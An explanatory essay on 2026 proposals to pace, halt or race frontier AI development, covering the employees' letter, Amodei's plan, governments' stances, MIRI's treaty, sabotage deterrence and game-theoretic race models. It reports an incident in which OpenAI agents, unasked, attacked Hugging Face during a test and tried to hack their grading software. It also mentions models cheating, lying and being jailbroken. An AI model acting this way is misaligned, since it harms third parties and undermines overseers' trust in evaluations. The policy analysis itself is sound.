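On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country dares to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

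The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but left for later the decision on whether to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. That probably helped it attract senior people. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies.

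OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that the talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports.

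Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, which then helps more. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

His other reason is a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at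 other companies, including his own.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
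2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The steps needn't come in that order. Amodei said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

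Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not back any specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is close to the opposite of what Amodei had asked for, because a company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to build the next one.

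Both governments were hostile to the proposal. Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" in refusing it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook" and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the Chinese critics some grounds for this, because he wanted pacing that would keep the United States in the lead and tighter controls on chips going to China.

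Some American state politicians agreed with him. In September, the lead lawmakers behind what they described as the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety sent the companies a letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) posted. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on the idea. Its five elements are compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Amodei also rejected the rival camp's position, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

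### Governments and the United Nations

Governments have mostly asked for something vaguer than what either camp wants. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his last address to world leaders. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The following day, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

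Guterres made a more definite proposal on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he described as "a common foundation for AI safety", dpa-AFX reports. According to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, he wanted the framework backed by credible, independent oversight. The summit was also a chance for countries to make their risk assessments comparable, share lessons from serious incidents and learn to test AI under local conditions. He said none of this required a single model of regulation for everyone.

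Nothing Guterres proposed would slow a training run either. But both camps could use his proposals, because a country can't agree to limit dangerous capabilities until it and its partners can measure them in the same way. He described the problem in bolder terms than his proposals, saying that power was passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons", in the biggest such transfer in human history.

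In a video message to the summit, Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. That would give a voluntary declaration some force, since a developer that refused would lose customers. The requirement would have the most effect in large markets, because a country as small as Barbados could put little pressure on OpenAI by closing its market.

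### The proposals compared

Aguirre, FLI's president, responded to the September speeches with four demands of his own, which he wants every country to adopt at once. The main ones are licences for AI companies and a halt to recursive self-improvement. The table includes them because they fall between the two camps.

| Proposal | What it limits | Whom it binds | What triggers the limit | What ends it | Who checks |
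|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Any attempt to develop it | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Left open |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, chip clusters and some AI research | Signatories, with pressure on other states | 10²² FLOP for monitoring, 10²⁴ for the ban | Safety conditions that negotiators would settle | A joint technical body, inspectors, and both powers' intelligence services |
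| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Nobody yet; it asks the US government for help | A later decision to slow automated AI research | Left open | Tools that do not exist yet |
| Amodei's three steps | The rate at which capabilities improve | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other states if possible | Safety work falling behind capabilities | Evaluators' confirmation that a company took adequate time | Embedded outside evaluators |
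| Aguirre's demands | Unlicensed systems and recursive self-improvement | AI companies, country by country | Plans to develop or release a system | A guarantee that the system is safe and controllable | National licensing bodies |
| Guterres's framework | Nothing directly | UN member states | Agreement to start talks | Left open | Independent oversight mechanisms |

A prohibition is not always the stricter option in the short run. On Mowshowitz's reading, FLI's statement would hardly affect the next few models, while Amodei's plan would slow them. MIRI's treaty would stop them.

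Pacing also becomes harder to distinguish from prohibition if evaluators can withhold approval. If a developer may not start its next training run until outsiders confirm that the last model is safe, and they never do, its development halts. Pacing would then differ from prohibition mainly in its default, since development continues unless someone finds a problem, whereas under MIRI's treaty it stays stopped until someone shows that it's safe. Amodei plainly expects the evaluators to approve most of the time.

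### Whether gradual work can make superintelligence safe

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people much or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that if a slowdown gave researchers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

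Whether he's right depends on how much alignment research is left. If critical capability is three years away and alignment needs five more years of research, a two-year delay closes the gap. If alignment needs twenty-five years, the same delay does little more than postpone the disaster.

MIRI expects something more like the second case. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure, so lessons from today's models may not carry over when they matter most. They are also sceptical of using AI to speed up alignment research. Early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Someone would also have to ensure that the systems doing the research were aligned, or at least under control.

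Neither side has proved its case. Amodei asserts that safe AI is possible and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their claim that alignment is very hard. They point to models that cheat on tasks, lie to users and fall for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but they don't rule out steady improvement.

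One of MIRI's arguments for a halt doesn't depend on alignment being nearly impossible. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and no government would accept odds anywhere near that from a nuclear power station. This is a strong reason for drastic action, but it doesn't show that a halt is the right action. A halt has its own dangers, and Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence despite the agreement. The choice between a halt and pacing depends on how much more a halt would lower the 10%, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

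Amodei objects that delaying AI would also harm people. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. MIRI's treaty would allow narrow medical AI, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, since Amodei expects the largest gains from general systems.

MIRI also rejects the employees' idea of preparing a brake for later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, considers smaller steps that would only keep the option of a halt open. It says "We don't recommend that course of action", arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it's too late. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, and that every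 year of waiting puts more chips in more places.

The camps could start with the same steps. MIRI's path to a treaty begins with limited transparency between the United States and China, talks between senior officials, and research into verification. These are most of what the letter's signatories requested. The camps would disagree later, once the verification tools worked and someone had to decide whether to use them.

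### Whether the racing companies can lead a slowdown

Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but argued that the companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, since they "have already lost control of their products". Besides licences and the halt to recursive self-improvement, he wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm and a market ban on companies that fail basic safety requirements. Under all of these measures, a court or a ministry would make the decision.

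Financial interests are a further reason for suspicion. Some readers took Amodei's first essay for marketing because Anthropic's share sale was approaching. Letting the leading companies set their own pace might also protect them from smaller competitors. But Amodei could be self-interested and still be right about the danger, and his account of the July attack doesn't depend on his motives.

Amodei agrees with part of the criticism. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he proposes the evaluators so that companies' promises can be checked. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the safety rules.

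Mowshowitz supports most of these measures but doubts they will have much effect. He says evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. A company could also write its risk report to satisfy the law while actually doing something else.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to Amodei's "race to the top", the theory that a leading company that behaves responsibly gets its competitors to do the same. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, they push other companies to adopt it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. If he is right, the race speeds everyone up while spreading standards that wouldn't be enough.

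The pacing camp can reply that a prohibition also needs trust. MIRI's treaty would move the decision from the companies to the US and Chinese governments, neither of which has shown much interest. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if the democracies stopped. The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers that a coalition could enforce a halt without including every country if its members controlled the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

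Amodei hasn't said clearly whether he would accept a pause that bound everyone, though Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander have both pressed the question. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a reason to oppose a pause that only democracies observe, but it mostly disappears if China stops too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that people can build it safely, would still apply. If they are enough for him to refuse even a universal, verified pause, better inspections won't persuade him to accept MIRI's position.

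## The case for staying ahead

Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is also the US government's main reason for racing. Other defenders of the race add that a country needs the best AI to protect itself from everyone else's, that people will die because of delay, and that only a leader can take the time to be careful. These arguments depend on different facts, so refuting one does not refute the others.

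### Rivals will not stop

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out the official American position. It describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The plan therefore favours lighter regulation, faster data centre construction, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls on the chips adversaries can buy.

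Donald Trump has mostly held this position. In September 2026 he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that he also said some of what they wanted would not happen. Later that month he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He expected "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place (Mint, *Trump’s AI game plan*). On 20 November, just after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026).

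The argument can persuade even someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If the United States stopped training stronger models for two years and China continued at its usual pace, Chinese developers would catch up within the first year and then lead for well over a year. The dangerous system would arrive slightly later, and Beijing would oversee it instead of Washington. Chinese officials can reason the same way about an American lead, which sustains a security dilemma.

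An agreement that bound both sides would mostly answer this argument, as it would Amodei's fear. Trump went further in September, objecting to cooperation with China because America was leading. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked. Better inspections wouldn't persuade a government that thinks this way.

In May, Bessent said Washington could have useful talks with Beijing "because we are in the lead", as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. He may be right that a leader bargains from strength, but a leader also has less reason to bargain. In November he wanted the two governments to share methods for testing models while they "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)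 reports that Trump had also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but had given no details.

The argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing at about their present speed if the Americans stopped, which isn't obvious. Part of their progress comes from distilling American models, and they would have no new ones to distil. They also want American chips. Trump doubts that withholding chips achieves much, because "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". If he is right, the Action Plan's export controls will delay China less than the White House hopes. Otherwise, the United States can slow China as well as itself, and would lose less by restraint than the argument assumes.

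### China's declared aims

The Chinese government doesn't describe itself as racing. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) three days after the American plan appeared. The Chinese plan calls AI "an international public good" and proposes the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing it. It says richer countries should help poorer ones obtain computing power and data. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, a system for testing models, and shared information about threats. It also calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", a description that fits the American chip controls, though the text doesn't mention them.

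Xi (2026) repeated most of this in July 2026, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to placing one country's security above that of others. He also said AI must always stay under human control and governments should keep improving their measures against losing that control.

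In the same speech, Xi welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. He had promoted it at a 2025 summit as a body that could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement, Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports. They include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and ten African states, according to Mediafax's *China vrea să conducă lumea în era AI* ("China wants to lead the world in the AI era"). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Several Chinese departments issued a plan the same day that covers access to data and computing power and the promotion of open-source models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation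 on AI* (2026).

American officials see these efforts as a bid for influence. The Action Plan accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it tells American diplomats to "counter authoritarian influence". Both accounts could be true, since an official from a poor country who learns to run a hospital system on Chinese software benefits and also picks up Chinese technical standards. Mediafax says WAICO could give Beijing a permanent platform for influencing such standards.

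Washington similarly wants to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications so that its allies don't come to depend on a rival. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds that this plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into compliance. Tech Policy Press's *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests that the administration is less worried about Chinese influence than about burdensome international rules.

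The United States and China also disagree about where countries should make the rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, lists the role of the United Nations among the obstacles to cooperation. China has many potential supporters among the developing countries at the UN, while the United States has more influence in talks with one country at a time, or with allies that need its chips.

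None of these Chinese documents proposes a slowdown, a ban or a limit on compute. The 2025 plan encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and calls for data centres to be built faster. Xi wants AI to advance "with both speed and stability". The documents therefore support the American claim that China won't stop on its own, but give little support to the idea that it is racing for dominance.

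A government that wanted dominance probably wouldn't tell foreign delegates. The phone calls in which ten Chinese agencies pressed one developer to hurry suggest more urgency than Xi's speeches do. The evidence from China's investments is mixed. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in 2025 that China was concentrating on AI in factories, according to Sky News Arabia. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 34,000 in the United States. But Froman also cited an estimate by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that Chinese models were only three to six months behind, which suggests that China wasn't neglecting them.

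### Defence against other people's AI

With a strong AI model, attackers and defenders can both search software for flaws much faster than a person can. The Action Plan describes both uses and argues that operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure can stay ahead of attackers by adopting AI tools. It also treats the risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. American officials can test whether those models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prepare before a hostile state has anything similar.

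Bessent has made the military version of this argument. In December 2025 he said Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could defeat it, according to Report's *ABŞ maliyyə naziri* (2025) ("US Treasury secretary"). In November 2026 he told CNBC that the best defence was for American labs "to continue at the frontier".

Suppose an American model is the first able to find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software. It finds one in January, the software's maker releases a fix in March, and the hospitals install it by June. When a rival's model reaches the same level in August, the rival can't use that flaw to attack the hospitals. If the rival had been first, it might have attacked before the hospitals knew about the flaw.

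The argument from defence depends on whether defenders can find and fix weaknesses before the lead runs out. A hospital that waits until December to install the repair is exposed for four months, however good the American model was. The White House acknowledges that many operators of critical infrastructure have little money, so such delays may be common. A longer lead would help defenders, but paying hospitals to install repairs sooner would also help and doesn't require a race.

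Some threats can't be countered quickly. If a model helps someone design a dangerous virus, a better model can't immunise the population overnight. The Action Plan's main proposal for this threat is to require laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. Such screening is worth having whichever country has the best model.

Bessent also claimed, wrongly, that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face without being asked. If frontier developers can cause attacks by accident, keeping them at the frontier adds to the threat as well as the defence. The argument for staying ahead still holds some force against a hostile state that won't stop, but only if the defender controls its own systems.

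### The cost of delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it by a year would lead to deaths. In the best-known optimistic forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The Action Plan promises new drugs and materials and an industrial revolution, but it does not estimate the harm a delay would do. Trump described the loss in financial terms when he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports.

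The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out the argument about lives in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He mostly considers the interests of people alive now. Since all of them will otherwise die of something, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence might reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that it kills everyone instead, building it gives each person 1,400(1 − *p*) expected years, compared with 40 if nobody ever builds it. Building it gives more expected years whenever *p* is below about 97%.

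That startling number comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas pacing is about when to build it. Bostrom's fuller models include timing, and in many of them the best course is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

A rougher calculation gives an idea of how much a delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a successful superintelligence would save everyone alive when it arrives, and launching today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, then launching now would save 90% of today's population on average. Waiting a year would save as many people if it lowered the risk to about 9.3%. A ten-year wait would have to lower it to about 3%, and after fourteen years even a perfectly safe launch would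 save fewer people than launching now.

Even on these assumptions, which strongly favour speed, a short slowdown is worthwhile if it makes AI noticeably safer, but a halt lasting decades, as MIRI's treaty might, is not. Counting future generations as well changes the result, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a twenty-year delay would affect only a tiny part of human history. Much of the disagreement about how bad a delay would be is therefore about whether to count future generations.

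The calculation also depends on medical progress being limited by the quality of frontier models. If clinical trials and cautious hospitals delay cures more than limited AI capability does, slowing frontier development would cause fewer deaths than the calculation implies. The White House's own plan gives some support to this view. It says the bottleneck for AI's benefits today is "not necessarily the availability of models" and points to slow adoption, with healthcare as an example. A government could speed up adoption in hospitals while slowing the next generation of models. This argument is weaker if Amodei is right that the largest medical gains need much more capable systems.

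### Spending a lead on caution

Some people who fear an accident want to win the race so that they can be careful at the end of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to begin automating AI research within a few years, and thought the period just after that would be the most dangerous. A developer with a two-year lead could stop for six months during that period to work on alignment and still finish first, while one only two months ahead of its rival would have to hurry through.

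Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to build its largest computing clusters at home and protect its labs from Chinese spies. He expected the government to take over the final stage as a national project. Once America and its allies were clearly winning, he argued, they could offer their adversaries a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a related strategy that he called an entente. Democracies would gain an advantage by scaling quickly and denying advanced chips to their adversaries, then offer AI's benefits to countries that joined them. There he mainly wanted to stop dictatorships from dominating the world. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he connected the strategy more directly to safety, arguing that chip controls would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build AI more carefully.

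By September 2026 he wanted to start using the lead over China to gain time for safety work, and his pacing plan asked developers in democratic countries to agree on limits. The lead wasn't enough by itself, because several rival companies share it. The top place among individual developers changes hands every few weeks, so no company could stop for six months and still be first. The companies can turn their shared lead into time for safety work only through an agreement or a law.

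This argument holds only if the leader is far enough ahead, knows it, and chooses to use the time its lead provides. The present US government looks unlikely to meet the last condition. Mint reports that Trump said in September that the United States was ahead of every other country and that he wanted to "keep it that way". Using the time means giving up some of the lead, which someone who always wants to keep all of it will never do.

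A careful leader could also have a good reason to wait before slowing down. If the most dangerous period is still ahead, it makes sense to save the lead until then. But rivals and voters have no way to tell a developer that is saving its lead from one that will never slow down. A leader could make its intention more believable by committing in advance to stop if a test gives a specified result, and by letting outsiders check the result.

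### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would try to stop a government project like Aschenbrenner's before it finished. A state that built superintelligence could dominate the others if it kept control of it, and everyone could die if it didn't. Either prospect gives other states a strong reason to sabotage the project.

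Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike against it. Sabotage could begin with spying and move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run or damage a power supply. As a last resort, a state could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make the stand-off more stable by telling each other what they would attack and in what circumstances, building data centres far from cities, and developing inspections that could reassure rivals.

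The threat could restrain even a government that would rather win the race than have both sides hold back. In the earlier game, government A had this preference, scoring winning alone as 4 and joint restraint as 3. Suppose A scores a wrecked project as 1, and let *q* be the chance that its rival would wreck it. Racing is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* is above one third, so A does better to hold back. Each side only has to believe the other's threat, not trust its intentions.

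The main difficulty is deciding what would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions one week and train a stronger model the next. One natural red line would be AI that helps to build its own successors. Amodei says companies have already reached that point, and no government is known to have sabotaged them for it. If the line is too high, an attack may come too late, especially when the decisive advance is a better algorithm, which satellites cannot see. If it is too low, false alarms become likely. A state that investigated ten suspicious projects a year and wrongly attacked one in twenty would have about a 40% chance of at least one mistaken attack each year.

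A mistaken attack could start a war. The attacker might consider a strike on a data centre in Texas a limited measure, but the United States would probably see it as an attack on its territory. The victim of a cyberattack could also blame the wrong country. Nuclear deterrence mostly threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, on evidence it may be unable to publish. Leaders may therefore hesitate to carry out the threat, and a rival who expects this has less reason to hold back.

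Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that governments will be tempted to sabotage a dangerous project whether or not anyone adopts their doctrine, so it is better to discuss the thresholds beforehand. That is a good reason for talks, but the doctrine still depends on states being able to notice a bid for superintelligence in time and stop it without a war. MIRI's treaty also allows attacks on data centres as a last resort, but under its limits on chips and training compute, everyone would at least know in advance what counts as a breach.

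## Models of how a race lowers safety

Aschenbrenner argued that a developer two years ahead of its rival could stop for safety work, while one only two months ahead would have to hurry. A decade earlier, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had expressed much the same idea as a formula. Its model leaves out a great deal, but it is small enough to work through by hand, and the later models are easiest to understand as changes to it.

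### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources and lies between 0 and a maximum μ. It picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

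Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by going below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by skimping. If it goes just below that level, it wins and expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). So it undercuts the leader when

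*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%, and at 0.3 it is zero. The trailing team never wins in these cases, and the leader takes the risk only to keep that team from trying to win.

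Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, so advocates of a larger American lead and advocates of better relations with China could both cite this result. But a single policy can change both. If chip controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would drop from 60% to 50%.

Armstrong and his co-authors then assign each team a random capability between 0 and μ. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which for μ = 1 is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity the leader's safety equals the gap, so the average chance of disaster is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the second-best team is, on average, closer to the leader. This supports the worry that breaking up the largest AI companies could make them race harder.

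The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety. *Racing to the precipice* therefore recommends steering research towards approaches that reward recklessness less. It also recommends building trust and merging teams. Teams could also lower enmity by promising that the winner will share some of its gains with everyone else, since losing would then hurt less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to such a promise.

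### When knowing more is dangerous

The paper's most surprising finding is that information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If two teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and turning a loss into a win raises its payoff by *se*. The cut also lowers its payoff by ε in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*). With μ and *e* both at 1, the teams choose a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 67% when they have the information.

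The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that information can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or just spoil a victory it already had. A team that learns the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide the outcome.

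Armstrong and his co-authors write in their abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about each other. The last row of the table is an exception, which they acknowledge in the body of the paper. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts corners in case its rival is weak too. If enmity is moderate and the weak team learns that its rival is far ahead, both teams may cut fewer corners.

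In this model the state with the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to Δ/*e*. When *m* is low, skimping on safety raises a state's chance of winning so little that both states are careful.

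Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, letting each side know its rival's capability as well as its own makes the race more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer when *m* is below that.

They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This pattern fits the model, but the war explains it at least as well. Decisiveness is also hard to measure for AI. Scaling makes progress fairly predictable, which suggests a high *m*, but the lead among developers changes too often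 for small advantages to decide much.

### What the model assumes

In Armstrong's model, the first team to finish the race takes the only prize. Each unit of safety a team adds slows it by one unit of speed. The teams choose once, cannot make binding agreements, and face no regulator. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk rather than how likely an AI disaster is.

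Only the winner's precautions matter in the model, which probably makes it too optimistic. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state is then only partly responsible for the outcome, and some of the benefit of its caution goes to a rival it wants to beat. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both states are equally responsible, each takes half the precautions it would otherwise take.

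*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the fixed exchange of speed for safety with a limited budget of resources, which firms divide between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and reaching it safely. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so a crowded race is more dangerous, as Armstrong also concludes.

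They also find a critical market size, above which firms race for AGI even though they expect its arrival to leave them worse off. This can be rational, because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if a competitor causes a disaster. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A government that wanted to limit compute to improve safety would therefore need to know which side its industry was on.

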